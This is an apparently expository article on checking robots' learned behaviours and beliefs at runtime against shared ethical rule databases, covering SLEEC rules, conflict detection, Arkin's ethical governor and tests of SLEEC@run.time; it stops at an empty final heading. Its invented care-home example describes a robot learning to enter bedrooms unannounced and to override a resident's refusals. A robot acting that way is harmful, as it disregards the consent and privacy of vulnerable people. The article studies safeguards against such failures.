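# Runtime checking of robot-learned behaviours and beliefs against shared ethical rule databases

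## What the proposal is and where it came from

Runtime ethical checking is a proposed safeguard for robots that keep learning after they are sold. The robot would check each new behaviour it learns, or belief it forms about the people around it, against a set of ethical, social and legal rules before acting on it. A central body would maintain these rules in an external database that many robots share. "Belief" here means anything the robot's software treats as true when it chooses an action, whether a fact, a generalisation about people or a norm it has inferred, and does not imply that the robot has a mind.

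The proposal concerns robots in homes, hospitals and schools, which have to adapt to buildings and people their designers never saw. Most factory robots don't need runtime checking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, the typical industrial robot follows a completely defined script with very little sensing and no learning, so its makers can examine the script before the robot is put to work.

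### How a robot goes on learning

Roboticists use the word "learning" for several processes. *Éthique de la recherche en robotique* (2014), a report by CERNA, the French advisory commission on research ethics in computing, sorts them by their results. A robot may build a model of its surroundings, such as a map made while exploring a building. It may group its perceptions into categories, so that many views of many chairs become "chair". Or it may gain or improve a skill, such as juggling or pressing a door handle correctly. Maps and categories are beliefs in the sense just given, and skills are learned behaviours, meaning ways of acting that no designer wrote out.

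A robot in service can acquire new behaviours and beliefs in several ways. In reinforcement learning, the robot acts and receives a numerical reward or penalty, and its software shifts towards the actions that scored well. CERNA gives the example of a robot that learns to avoid obstacles because its algorithm disfavours movements that end in a collision. The reward or penalty comes only after the action, which matters much more if the robot hits a frail person than if it hits a cardboard box.

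Learning from demonstration uses examples instead of a reward. A person performs the task, or guides the robot's arm through it, and the software fits a policy (a function from what the robot perceives to what it does next) that reproduces the demonstrated behaviour. The method copies whatever the examples have in common, including shortcuts the demonstrator never meant to teach.

A robot can plan with a language model without any practice. The robot's software gives the model an instruction in ordinary words and a list of the actions the robot can perform, and the model returns a sequence of steps. That sequence may be one nobody has written or tried before, even if the model has not changed since the robot left the factory. A robot can also download a skill or a map from a platform where robots share what they have learned. It then acts on experience gathered in another building, perhaps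 by a robot with a different body.

### An invented example

In an invented example, a care home buys a robot to carry drinks and clean linen to bedrooms, and the robot learns its rounds by watching staff. The staff are short of time and walk into bedrooms without knocking, so the robot learns to do the same. One resident often refuses a drink and then takes it when a carer insists. After some weeks of this, the robot's software infers that it can ignore her refusals.

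The robot is working properly, and its learning algorithm found two regularities that really were in its data. Entering without knocking is a learned behaviour that anyone in the corridor can see. The conclusion about the resident is a belief, which stays hidden until it changes what the robot does. By then, the robot may be pressing her to take a cup after she has said no.

### Why review before sale cannot cover this

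An inspector could have tested this robot for a year before delivery and found nothing wrong, because both items came from one building's staff after delivery. Two robots of the same model would no longer behave alike after a month in different homes.

*COMEST ziņojums par robotikas ētiku* (2017) describes the general problem. It is the Latvian edition of a report by COMEST, UNESCO's commission on the ethics of science and technology. The report divides robots into deterministic and cognitive ones. A program fixes everything a deterministic robot does, however complicated the robot is, so a reviewer can in principle check all of its behaviour. A cognitive robot recalibrates its own algorithms from experience. People can predict its decisions only statistically, and COMEST warns that its conduct outside the environment it learned in could be catastrophic.

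CERNA instead describes a continuum from the driverless metro, which is wholly predictable, to the autonomous robot in a complex setting. It attributes unpredictability to errors in sensing, interpretation and execution as well as to learning. This seems more accurate, but it poses a difficulty for the proposal because a robot that has learned nothing new can still surprise people, and a check that looks only at newly learned items will miss those surprises.

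A manufacturer could try to avoid the difficulty by disabling learning before the robot ships. This works for reinforcement learning and learning from demonstration, but the robot then cannot adapt to the home it serves. It works less well for language-model planning, because a frozen model still produces new plans for new instructions. Manufacturers could instead review each update as it arises, which is feasible for a skill that ten thousand robots will download but hardly feasible for a habit that one robot picked up from one carer.

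### The argument from novel goals

So far the robot has only found new ways to do existing jobs. In *What if*, a short paper from Oxford Brookes University, Rolf and Crook consider robots that form new goals. They ask what would follow if someone built such robots, without arguing that anyone should. They start from the premise that designers at present keep a robot within agreed norms by fixing its goals in advance. In a sufficiently varied environment, nobody can list all the goals the robot will need, so it must be able to create some. Once it can, fixed goals no longer keep it within those norms, and it needs some other way to judge a goal before adopting it.

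A robot can get new goals from instructions. If an owner sends a household robot to get cash from the bank, the robot has to work out how to cross roads, queue and operate the cash machine. It also has to tell getting cash from stealing it. Rolf and Crook point out that a purely domestic robot might have no concept of possession, because at home it takes any object its owner wants. If the cash machine refuses the card, such a robot may not distinguish stealing the money from ordinary fetching.

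A robot can also form new goals on its own initiative. In one example, a robot notices a hungry visitor and cooks beef burgers, but the visitor turns out to be vegetarian. In another, a robot notices that a neighbour's barking dog annoys the robot's owner and silences the dog, perhaps by killing it. The robot may mispredict what its action will do, and it may also misjudge whether the result is good or bad. Better simulation helps only with the first problem.

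Whether a goal counts as novel depends on the point of view. A planner that splits a given task into sub-goals stays inside the original design, so Rolf and Crook do not count those sub-goals as truly new. To an engineer, though, any behaviour that nobody foresaw or designed is novel. The care-home robot's unannounced entry is novel in this second sense, even though its internal goal is still to deliver linen. A check of the robot's goals alone would therefore not flag the entry.

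Rolf and Crook accept the need for a judge but reject simple rule sets for the role. They argue that writing rules for every circumstance is as hopeless as listing every goal. Rules also give poor guidance where every option does harm, as in the trolley problem, and they become harder to keep consistent as their number grows. A shared, updatable database partly answers the objection about incompleteness, because its maintainers can add a rule for every robot after one robot fails, although the first failure still happens. Handing hard cases to a person partly answers the trolley problem. But a shared database makes consistency harder, since it serves many robots in many places and will hold more rules than any single robot would need.

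They themselves prefer a learned "social value system". The robot would treat acceptance by the people around it as a reward, alongside built-in drives, and would predict how much acceptance a possible goal would bring. They concede that such a robot could also acquire human failings, and cite Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. In the care home this would show at once, because the staff whose approval the robot encounters most often do not knock. That is a strong reason to hold the robot to a standard that the people around it cannot change.

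### The five steps

Put in full, the proposal has the robot, or software attached to it, do the following.

1. Detect the new item. The care-home robot used to knock and wait; its log now contains door openings with no knock before them. The belief about the resident is harder to find. It may be a line in a stored profile, or it may exist only as a pattern across thousands of numerical parameters.
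2. Describe the item in the vocabulary of the rules. "Enters an occupied bedroom unannounced" will match a rule on privacy. "Opens door 14 by the fastest method" describes the same movement and will match nothing.
3. Fetch the rules that apply. For the bedroom these would include rules on privacy and consent, any exception for emergencies, and whatever the law of the country adds.
4. Compare the description with those rules.
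5. Allow the item, amend it, refuse it or ask a person. An amended behaviour might be to knock, wait for an answer and go in unasked only if the robot detects a fall. The belief that refusals do not count is a candidate for refusal, unless someone with the authority to do so has arranged for another person to decide on the resident's behalf, which the robot cannot settle alone.

Each step depends on the ones before it. A belief must be detected before it can be described, and the comparison is useless if the description is wrong. A monitor, which observes the robot and reports violations, can carry out every step up to and including the comparison. Amending or refusing requires an enforcer, which can block, replace or add actions.

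The robot could check a behaviour or belief once, on learning it, or each time before using it. Checking once takes less computation, but a single verdict on a behaviour will sometimes be wrong. For example, entering without knocking is normally wrong, but it is right when someone is lying on the floor.

A robot could fall back on asking a person. CERNA describes an elementary form of this, in which the robot performs certain actions only after the operator or user has confirmed them in dialogue. The commission also recognised complications. A robot in a specialised setting may have an operator on the spot, while one in a private home may have only a remote operator, and the user may be physically or mentally impaired. At times the robot will also have classified a situation as a probable emergency and be unable to reach anyone. In the care home, the person it would most likely ask is the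 carer who set the bad example, and the alternative is the resident whose answers it has learned to discount.

### Design time, training time and runtime

Engineers can put ethical limits on a robot at three points, and the proposal concerns only the last. Design-time safeguards are choices made before the robot goes into use, such as giving it no means of opening bedroom doors or capping the force of its arm. The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) takes this approach when it calls on developers to build in ethics "at the outset". These limits are dependable but blunt, since a robot that cannot open bedroom doors won't intrude on anyone inside but also can't deliver linen there.

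Training-time safeguards shape the policy itself. Engineers might penalise unannounced entry during reinforcement learning, or remove demonstrations in which staff failed to knock. The robot then tends to behave well, but the tendency is part of the policy, so nobody can read or change it as a rule, and later learning on the job can erode it. Rolf and Crook's social value system is also a training-time safeguard, even though its training continues after sale, because it shapes what the robot values and does not consult a separate rule.

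A runtime check tests a learned behaviour or belief while the robot is operating, against a rule that does not change when the robot's policy does. The main advantage is that even if the care home's staff retrain the robot by bad example every day, the rule on knocking stays the same. The drawback is that the robot must recognise the situation, find the relevant rule and apply it in the time available, with the sensors it has. It would be sensible for a manufacturer to use all three kinds of safeguard.

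### Where the parts came from

The five-step scheme is a composite. Its parts come from separate proposals, several of which their authors meant for other purposes.

The oldest part of the proposal is the idea that robots should follow explicit, ranked rules, which UNESCO traces to Isaac Asimov's fiction. In a 1942 story, Asimov gave his robots three laws, each overridden by those before it: do not harm a human or allow one to come to harm, obey orders, and protect yourself. Engineering versions came much later. Grinbaum, Chatila and colleagues (2017), in an English summary of CERNA's recommendations, name Ronald Arkin's 2009 book on lethal military robots as a pioneering work. Arkin's "ethical governor" is a component that withholds permission to fire when a rule forbids it. The proposal takes from it both the comparison with rules and the power to refuse. The comparison can also be based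 on an action's outcomes. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) describes research on robots that would evaluate the consequences of their actions, for which roboticists have built a "consequence engine" that simulates an action before the robot performs it.

CERNA's contribution covers several steps of the proposal. Confirmation by a person is one form of the final step. Tracing, which means recording behaviour so that people can later explain it, provides the data for detection. Grinbaum and colleagues also ask three questions about any robot with moral rules: whether general rules apply to the case, how the robot ranks values when they conflict, and whether its software can tell apart situations that merely look alike. The description step depends on that last ability. CERNA put these questions to researchers at the design stage, while the runtime proposal would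 have the robot answer them as it operates.

CERNA itself doubted fixed rules. It declined to issue new ethical standards because it expected them to be out of date soon, and Grinbaum and colleagues conclude that an autonomous robot "cannot be equipped with completely adequate ethical rules" and that perfect tracing cannot be achieved. The concern about outdated rules is a reason not to seal them inside a robot, and it somewhat favours rules that a central body can revise. However, the objection that rules cannot be completely adequate applies to any database, including one that is revised centrally.

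The case for treating learning robots as a separate class comes from COMEST, as does the idea that a human should be able to take over when a robot may cause serious harm or death. However, COMEST's remedies for learning robots depend mostly on people: codes of practice for engineers and users, attention to values during design, and cautious introduction in small, closely watched settings. Other policy work of the period seems to have taken a similar approach, judging by the titles in PT-AI's *Policy Documents & Institutions*. This list of documents on robotics and AI includes a British "guide to the ethical design and application of robots" and *Ethically Aligned Design*, from the engineering body IEEE. The list stops at the end of 2019, when, its compilers explain, "every government, association and society started producing such work".

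The idea of a shared database comes from a different source, the platforms on which robots exchange maps and skills. The proposal would have those platforms carry rules as well. Checks on beliefs have the least precedent. Arkin's governor and the consequence engine both examine actions, and Rolf and Crook examine goals. The closest precedent is the question from Grinbaum and colleagues about whether a robot has read its situation correctly, which concerns accuracy. But a belief can be accurate and still be a bad one to act on, such as the belief that the resident in the care home usually takes the drink in the end.

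## How ethical rules are written so that a robot can apply them

A robot's software cannot directly apply a principle such as "respect residents' privacy". Before the care-home robot can check its habit of walking into bedrooms against a rule, someone has to restate the principle in terms of events the robot can sense and actions it can take. Researchers have developed one format, the SLEEC rule, in detail for care robots. SLEEC stands for the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms that the rules can express. A rule database could also hold formulas of deontic logic (the logic of obligation and permission), principles that software has learned from ethicists' verdicts on cases, or an ontology (a formal vocabulary of things and their relations).

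### From a principle to a SLEEC rule

A SLEEC rule has a trigger and a response. It may also have hedge clauses, which begin with "unless" and replace the response in particular circumstances. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) describes how to derive such rules, using the example of a robot that helps a person dress at home. The robot has cameras, a speaker, voice recognition and a touch screen, and it can open and close the curtains.

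The rule-writers, who should include users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and engineers, start from a list of principles. Townsend and colleagues use the seven duties of the philosopher W. D. Ross, among them justice and non-maleficence (avoiding harm), and add others from law, professional codes and custom. They do not rank these principles. A robot cannot apply an abstract principle directly, so the writers look for a proxy, something concrete that stands in for it. The user's assent, for example, can stand in for autonomy. The writers then match proxies to the robot's capabilities and draw a preliminary rule from each match. For example, a robot with voice recognition can take instructions from the user, and following them respects the user's autonomy, so a preliminary rule could be that the robot should open the curtains when the user asks.

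Next the writers look for trouble. The user of a dressing robot will often be undressed, and open curtains would expose them. Autonomy and privacy now conflict, and the writers have to judge which matters more in this setting. They record the judgement as a hedge clause and examine the longer rule again, until nobody raises a further concern. The finished rule reads, in substance:

- if the user asks the robot to open the curtains, it opens them,
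- unless the user is undressed, in which case it leaves them closed and explains why,
- unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them.

A rule can refer only to what the robot can detect or do. A rule about facial expressions is useless for a robot that cannot recognise them, although the need for the rule may lead engineers to add the capability. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) regard cancelling the robot as the correct result if the rule writers cannot find a stable combination of rules and capabilities.

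Townsend and colleagues concede that rules about privacy capture only some features of privacy, and that no one could list every exception. Rolf and Crook made a similar objection to rule sets in general. The objection is less serious for SLEEC rules, because they only constrain a robot whose main behaviour comes from another source. If a rule is missing, the robot continues its ordinary behaviour, which may be harmless or may be what needed checking.

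### The logic of "unless"

Software needs a single meaning for "unless", which people can leave a little vague in conversation. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023) consider the sentence "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome". Listeners tend to infer that Ana stays away if she is in Rome. But a speaker could add without contradiction that she might attend remotely from there, so the inference is not part of the sentence's meaning. They therefore follow the philosopher W. V. O. Quine in reading "A unless B" as only "if not B, then A". They use "in which case" to introduce what follows if B is true.

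Take a rule with trigger C0, hedge conditions C1 and C2, and responses O0, O1 and O2. Under their translation the robot must do:

- O0 if C0 holds and C1 does not,
- O1 if C0 and C1 hold and C2 does not,
- O2 if C0, C1 and C2 all hold.

Each hedge clause is an exception to the clause just before it, so C2 makes a difference only when C1 is true.

For the curtains, let a mean that the user asks, d that the user is dressed and h that the user is highly distressed. Let o be the obligation to open the curtains, n the obligation not to open them and s the obligation to explain. The rule becomes

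(a ∧ d → o) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o)

where ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and → means "if … then". When an undressed user who is not highly distressed asks for the curtains to be opened, only the middle part applies, and the robot must leave them closed and say why. Not everyone accepts this treatment. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) objects that using "unless" as a logical connective leads to inconsistencies, and reformulates the rule to avoid them.

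Someone also has to decide when each condition counts as true and how to treat missing information. In one rule set for a care robot, a room is "too warm" at 26 degrees Celsius or above. In the logic programs that Troquard and colleagues wrote for the curtain rule, a fact that nobody has entered counts as false. If the sensors fail to report that the user is dressed, the program treats the user as undressed and keeps the curtains shut unless it has a report of high distress. That mistake does little harm, but a program using the same convention would also treat an injured person as unhurt if nobody had reported the injury.

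### Rule S2 of a rehabilitation robot

The temperature threshold comes from *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026), which presents nine SLEEC rules for a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre and software to enforce them. The robot guides patients with diabetes through exercise and diet. Four researchers reviewed the rules in interviews, and their comments led to changes, including a new rule for patients who complain of tiredness. All four worked in computing-related fields and had published on SLEEC methods. No nurse or patient took part in these interviews, which is a weakness in a method that depends on consulting the people affected.

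Rule S2 applies during training sessions. It triggers when the patient is not exercising (C0), and by default the robot shows the next exercise after one minute. If the patient did fewer repetitions than expected (C1), the robot instead encourages them. If it has already encouraged them (C2), it asks for their input on its screen. If the patient has physical problems from the exercises (C3), it tells them that the session is suspended and alerts a nurse. The table gives the robot's obligation for each combination of conditions when C0 is true.

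| Fewer repetitions than expected (C1) | Already encouraged (C2) | Physical problem (C3) | What the robot must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | true or false | false | show the next exercise after one minute |
| true | false | false | encourage the patient |
| true | true | false | ask for input on the screen |
| true | true | true | suspend the session and alert the nurse |
| true | false | true | encourage the patient |
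| false | true or false | true | show the next exercise after one minute |

In the last row, the patient has done every repetition and was hurt doing them. Because C1 is false, the nested rule never reaches C3, and the robot shows the next exercise. In the row above, the patient stopped early because of pain, and the robot encourages them to continue.

De Sanctis and colleagues chose this order so that the robot would respond in proportion, avoid interrupting a session needlessly, and distinguish a passing lack of motivation from a real physical problem. This reasoning makes sense for a patient who has merely lost interest, but it does not help one who completes the set and then reports a strained shoulder. De Sanctis and colleagues also state that severe physical problems belong in the robot's default mission logic, outside the SLEEC rules. Leaving severe problems to other software is reasonable,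 but then the rules alone do not show whether the robot protects an injured patient, and someone still has to decide which problems are severe.

Calinescu and colleagues read the same kind of rule differently. On their reading, the robot gives the response attached to the last true exception, whether or not the earlier exceptions are true. A physical problem during S2 therefore always brings the nurse. Troquard and colleagues mention a way of bracketing the clauses that has this effect but do not adopt it.

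Both readings of the curtain rule give the same answer in every case, because its last hedge clause restores the default response. With S2, the two readings can give different answers. A shared database would therefore have to specify the reading along with the rule, or two robots could download identical text and treat the same injured patient in opposite ways.

### Alternatives to SLEEC rules

In the curtain formula, o and n are unrelated letters, so the logic allows both to be true, although no robot can open the curtains and also leave them closed. An engineer has to add the constraint that both can't be true by hand, as De Sanctis and colleagues do for opening and closing a door. Deontic logic builds in such a constraint by treating obligation as an operator. If p is "the robot knocks", then Op means that the robot ought to knock. An action is forbidden if the robot ought not to do it,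 and permitted if it is not forbidden. An axiom of the standard system prevents Op and O¬p from both being true, so software can detect the conflict without a hand-written constraint.

That axiom also rules out real dilemmas, in which the robot ought to do two incompatible things. The standard system is also poor at representing duties that arise from breaking other duties, such as apologising after entering without knocking, and logicians have devised many variants in response. Troquard and colleagues think these specialised logics are valuable for complex norms, but argue that SLEEC rules are simple enough for ordinary logic and the widely available software that handles it.

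Ranking ethical principles is one way to deal with dilemmas. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, recall a scheme from their work on uncrewed aircraft in which each principle describes something it would be unethical to cause or allow. A policy ranks the principles by how serious it is to break them, and allows ties. When every plan breaks a principle, a robot can then look for the least unethical plan. This partly answers Rolf and Crook's complaint that rules give no guidance in a trolley problem. But people have to agree on the ranking first, and a fixed order cannot reflect that privacy may matter more in a bedroom than in an emergency ward.

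Ethicists often agree more easily on a verdict than on the rule behind it. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson used this in a robot that reminds patients to take their medication. When a patient refuses a dose, the robot can accept the refusal, try again later or notify an overseer such as a doctor. The Andersons described each option by how far it satisfied or violated the duties to prevent harm, do good and respect autonomy. A learning program then searched for a principle that fitted ethicists' verdicts on a set of cases. Machine Ethics, a website on this kind of work, divides the process into collecting cases on which people agree, identifying the duties involved, forming a principle that balances them, and installing it in a system that can use it to choose and defend actions.

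Suppose ethicists agree that the robot should accept a patient's refusal of a vitamin pill but should notify the doctor about repeated refusals of an antibiotic. The learning program might infer the principle that preventing serious harm outweighs autonomy, while a small benefit does not. The robot could then use this principle to reach a verdict on a drug that no ethicist had considered, which it could not do with a list of SLEEC rules. But the principle covers only the duties its designers chose, and applying it depends on someone estimating how harmful a missed dose would be. It is also harder to maintain than a SLEEC rule, which a maintainer can correct by editing a clause. Correcting the principle requires adding a case and running the learning program again, which may change the verdict on other cases.

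Software cannot apply a rule about private spaces to "door 14" unless something connects the two. An ontology can do this by recording that door 14 leads to a resident's bedroom and that bedrooms are private spaces, which lets the software infer that the rule applies behind that door. The 2021 standard IEEE 7007 provides ontologies for "ethically driven" robots, covering norms and ethical principles, data protection, transparency and accountability, and the handling of ethical violations. The standard supplies terms and leaves the choice of rules to its users, so it would complement SLEEC rules in a database. It helps only if the robot correctly classifies what it perceives.

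### Finding contradictions before deployment

One person can read through nine rules, but a database for many robots would hold rules from writers who have never met. Software can search it for conflicts before any robot uses it. Calinescu and colleagues describe SLEEC-TK, a toolkit that translates rules into a notation for timed processes and passes them to a model checker, a program that explores the possible sequences of events. The toolkit looks for pairs of rules that no robot could always obey together, and for redundant pairs, in which obeying one rule always means obeying the other. For example, a rule to call for help within five minutes of a smoke alarm adds nothing to a rule to call within two minutes.

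Their example of a contradiction comes from a robot that supports a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Two of its rules are, in substance:

- R2: when the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- R3: when a person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.

If the person falls at minute 0 and refuses help, R3 forbids a call until minute 4. If the smoke alarm then sounds at minute 1, R2 requires a call by minute 3, before the ban ends. A human reader could easily miss this conflict because each rule seems sensible alone, and they clash only when the two events happen close together.

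Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to 1 minute. In the example, the robot can then call as soon as the alarm sounds, and even if the alarm and the fall coincide, it still has a minute in which to call. The change weakens R3, which now protects a refusal for one minute instead of four even when there is no fire. People have to decide what to give up once the checker finds a clash, and the rule writers could instead have made the smoke alarm an exception to R3.

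*LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that examines the rule set as a whole. It looks for redundant rules, rules that cannot be triggered without a violation, and rules that clash only in certain situations, as R2 and R3 do. It can also show that a rule set is too restrictive, because it blocks something the robot is supposed to do, or insufficient, because it allows something people have listed as undesirable.

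R3 forbids the robot from calling for help without the person's assent. This is too restrictive, because an unconscious person needs help most but cannot assent. The solution is to apply the ban only if the person is responsive and does not assent. The robot then needs a new way to test responsiveness, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply.

These faults seem to be common. In a preliminary study by Kolyakov and colleagues, eight people from fields including law, ethics, medicine and engineering wrote 233 rules, and the tool helped to identify 40 problems in them, about one for every six rules. The tests for restrictive and insufficient rule sets depend on people first listing what the robot must be able to do and what it must never do, so they will not reveal a danger that nobody has thought of.

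Troquard and colleagues take a simpler approach that lets any standard logic solver test their translated rules for consistency. However, their translation does not represent time, so once an engineer has added the constraint that the robot cannot both call and not call, the solver would report a clash between R2 and R3 even after the repair. They also prove that deciding whether a set of SLEEC rules implies a given obligation is coNP-complete. No known method therefore avoids very long computing times in the worst case, although small rule sets should cause no difficulty.

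A consistent set of rules can still contain a bad one. Rule S1 for the rehabilitation robot applies when the room is too warm but the patient wants the door closed for privacy. The robot should ask permission to keep the door open, "unless permission was not asked", in which case it does nothing. Under the nested reading, a robot that has not yet asked does nothing, so it never asks. This is probably a wording mistake, but because the rule contradicts no other rule, a search for contradictions would not find it.

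Approval by stakeholders does not guarantee a good result either. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home that had to respond to a fire in the dark. Its software followed the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. The developers gave people's safety a value of 10 and having the lights on a value of −1, for the electricity used. Because people needed light to find their way out, the lights were a means to their safety. The software therefore ruled out turning them on, even though the good effect far outweighed the bad one.

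Every entry in that model looked reasonable, and Dennis and Fisher think many people would have approved it without seeing the problem. They recommend testing ethical software on specific scenarios where the right answer is known, for example by checking that the house always evacuates its occupants in a fire. The maintainers of a rule database could keep a set of these scenarios and run them whenever anyone changes a rule.

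### Choosing the rules that fit the situation

Even a sound database will contain many rules that are irrelevant to what the robot is doing. De Sanctis and colleagues therefore give each rule a scope, such as "training time", "mealtime" or "anytime". The software adds the scope to the rule's trigger, so S2 cannot apply at lunch. This method is simple and easy to inspect, but it works best when the current scope can be determined from something as simple as the time or the building the robot is in.

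The psychologist Bertram Malle and the roboticist Matthias Scheutz have proposed a method modelled on how people use norms. In their account, human norms form a network, and features of a setting activate a group of them together. Someone who enters a library lowers their voice without searching through every norm they know. A robot would likewise store each norm with the contexts it belongs to, and activate the norms that match the objects, people and activities it perceives. Their formal models also give each norm a range of numbers to show how strongly the evidence supports it, because a robot that learns norms from people will encounter conflicting and incomplete evidence.

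Activating rules by context saves time, but a mistake about the context can switch off every relevant rule at once. If the care-home robot classifies a bedroom as another stop on its delivery round, it will not consider the privacy norms. A database could reduce this risk by keeping some rules active everywhere, as De Sanctis and colleagues do with their rules on sharing a patient's data and on requests for food outside mealtimes.

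Context also includes what particular people want. Troquard and colleagues give the example of a service desk where Ana has number 3 and Luc, who is blind, has number 5. Ana has agreed to give priority to blind people, and Luc has agreed to accept it. At turn 3 the system calls Luc and thanks Ana. The rule takes their preferences as input, so it can serve people with different wishes. Responding to a preference that nobody has entered is much harder. If the robot changes its own rules to accommodate one, it loses the assurance that came from checking them before deployment. Calinescu and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems.

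## Enforcing explicit rules while the robot runs

Arkin's ethical governor sits between the software that chooses a military robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. When the software proposes to fire, the governor turns what the robot perceives into statements such as "the target is near a cultural landmark". It then fetches the rules in force. Each rule is a record with its legal origin, a description in ordinary language, a logical formula, a label (prohibition or obligation) and an on/off setting. Rules from the laws of war are kept in a long-term store, which nobody can change without two-key permission. The rules of engagement for each mission are kept in a short-term store.

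The governor tests the prohibitions first and blocks the shot if the facts match any of them. Otherwise, it checks for an obligation to fire, such as an order to engage enemy convoys, and blocks the shot if there is none. If both tests allow firing, a routine searches the available weapons and release positions for the combination that would do the least harm to bystanders and buildings. It blocks the shot if the remaining harm is too great relative to the target's importance. After a block, the robot resumes its mission, and its planner receives the rule that caused the refusal.

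Arkin's prototype ran on a simulated uncrewed aircraft. In one scenario, the aircraft found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. In another, a convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor allowed the attack from a weapon release position that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The weapon data and the table of acceptable harm were hypothetical, and Arkin assumed that the robot could reliably tell soldiers from civilians.

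This governor withholds fire when an obligation is missing, which is the cautious outcome for a weapon. In a care home, doing nothing can cause harm, for example when a resident has fallen, so an enforcer there must also be able to start actions. Arkin told the robotics site Robohub that he believed the architecture could serve personal care robots, and that his group had developed an "intervening" governor to help manage patient-caregiver relationships. He could not tell the technology writer Paul Hyman whether the US Department of Defense meant to use the military version.

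### From sensor readings to obligations

SLEEC@run.time, software De Sanctis and colleagues built for their rehabilitation robot, runs alongside the robot's own software in a repeating cycle and can start actions. Suppose rule S2 is in force, a patient has stopped after six of ten repetitions, and the robot has already encouraged them once.

1. A monitor reads the sensors and converts the readings into the conditions that the rules use. A count of six becomes "fewer repetitions than expected".
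2. When a condition changes, the enforcer passes the new values to a server that holds the rules as an executable model.
3. The server runs the model for one step and returns the obligations that now apply. Here S2 returns "ask for input on the screen". An obligation can carry a delay, or a deadline with a fallback in case the robot misses it.
4. An executor translates the obligation into tasks for this particular robot, such as displaying a question.
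5. The robot's own behaviour manager carries out those tasks in place of whatever it had planned, once it reaches a state in which it can safely switch.

The model in the third step is an abstract state machine, a program that reads the current state and simultaneously applies every update whose condition holds. It contains the rules but no description of how the robot plans, so the planner can use any method, including learning.

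Arkin's governor tests an action the robot proposes, whereas SLEEC@run.time tests the situation and overrides the plan when a rule applies. SLEEC@run.time would catch the care-home robot's unannounced entries only if a rule had a condition for them, such as "the robot is at the door of an occupied bedroom and has not knocked". De Sanctis and colleagues assume the rule set is complete and call a state "ethics-respectful" when it triggers no rule, so a habit that no rule covers would pass.

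### Tests of SLEEC@run.time

De Sanctis and colleagues tested whether this chain produces the right obligations and how long it takes. They generated 750 cases by giving random values to the conditions in the nine rules, and listed the obligations the rules required in each. A TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot with a weak processor, stood in for the care robot. It sent the conditions over a wireless network to a workstation, which ran the enforcement software and sent back obligations. The returned obligations matched the expected ones in all 750 cases.

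The test program generated the sensor results, so the 750 cases measure how faithfully the software executes the rules. A correct translation of the rules should score 100 per cent. The cases don't test whether a camera can count repetitions or whether a robot can tell that a patient is in pain. They also don't test whether the rules are good. For example, when a patient finishes the set and is hurt, the robot passes if it follows S2 and shows the next exercise.

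The delays, in milliseconds, were as follows.

| Part of the system | Mean | Minimum | Maximum | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule model on its server | 1.68 | 1 | 64 | 8 |
| Enforcer, including the rule model | 43.6 | 35 | 297 | 56 |
| Whole chain | 76.1 | 63 | 104 | 93 |

A robot moving at one metre per second travels about 8 centimetres during the mean delay. Running the rules takes about 2 per cent of that time, and most of the rest is probably spent passing messages between programs. The enforcer's maximum time is longer than the whole chain's because the whole-chain figure covers only runs that produced an obligation, and most changes of condition produce none. The measurement ended when the obligation reached the robot. A working robot would also need time to interpret its camera images beforehand and to reach a safe moment for switching tasks afterwards. De Sanctis and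 colleagues also report an average of 0.113 milliseconds for 250 cases on a laptop. This is probably a misprint for seconds, because it is less than the rule model alone needed on the workstation.

To see how the delay grows with the rule set, they generated 110 artificial sets, from 10 rules of 2 clauses each to 60 rules of 20 clauses each, and ran 50 cases on every set. A clause is either a rule's default part or one of its "unless" parts. The rule model's time grew roughly as n^2.07, where n is the total number of clauses, so doubling the clauses roughly quadruples the time. The other components hardly slowed down. Sets about as large as the rehabilitation robot's, which has 23 clauses, took 3 milliseconds on average. Sets comparable to the largest published example they considered, which has 39 rules, took 15 milliseconds, and sets of around 300 clauses took up to about 300 milliseconds.

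De Sanctis and colleagues think that much larger rule sets are unlikely in practice. This is plausible for one robot with one job, but less so for a database that serves many kinds of robot. If the trend continued to 3,000 clauses, a single run of the model would take about half a minute, which is too slow for a robot at a bedroom door. The robot would have to load only the rules for its own building and tasks. Giving each rule a scope, such as "mealtime", is not enough, because the rule stays in the model even when it doesn't apply.

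The four researchers who reviewed the nine rules judged their content and wording, not the running system. They disagreed about the purpose of a clause that stops the robot from sharing a patient's data without consent. Two thought the clause protected autonomy, while another considered it a legal requirement, and De Sanctis and colleagues adopted the legal reading. The robot behaves the same either way, but the purpose would matter to anyone who later had to weigh the clause against another rule.

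De Sanctis and colleagues then demonstrated the enforcer on ARI, a humanoid made by PAL Robotics. They connected it to functions that ARI already had and ran rule S2. The robot displayed an exercise and, when the conditions required it, asked the user how to proceed. The ARI prototype does not yet implement time limits on obligations, such as the one-minute rest in S2. The demonstration shows that the software can control a real humanoid, but it covered only one of the nine rules.

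### Shields for learned policies

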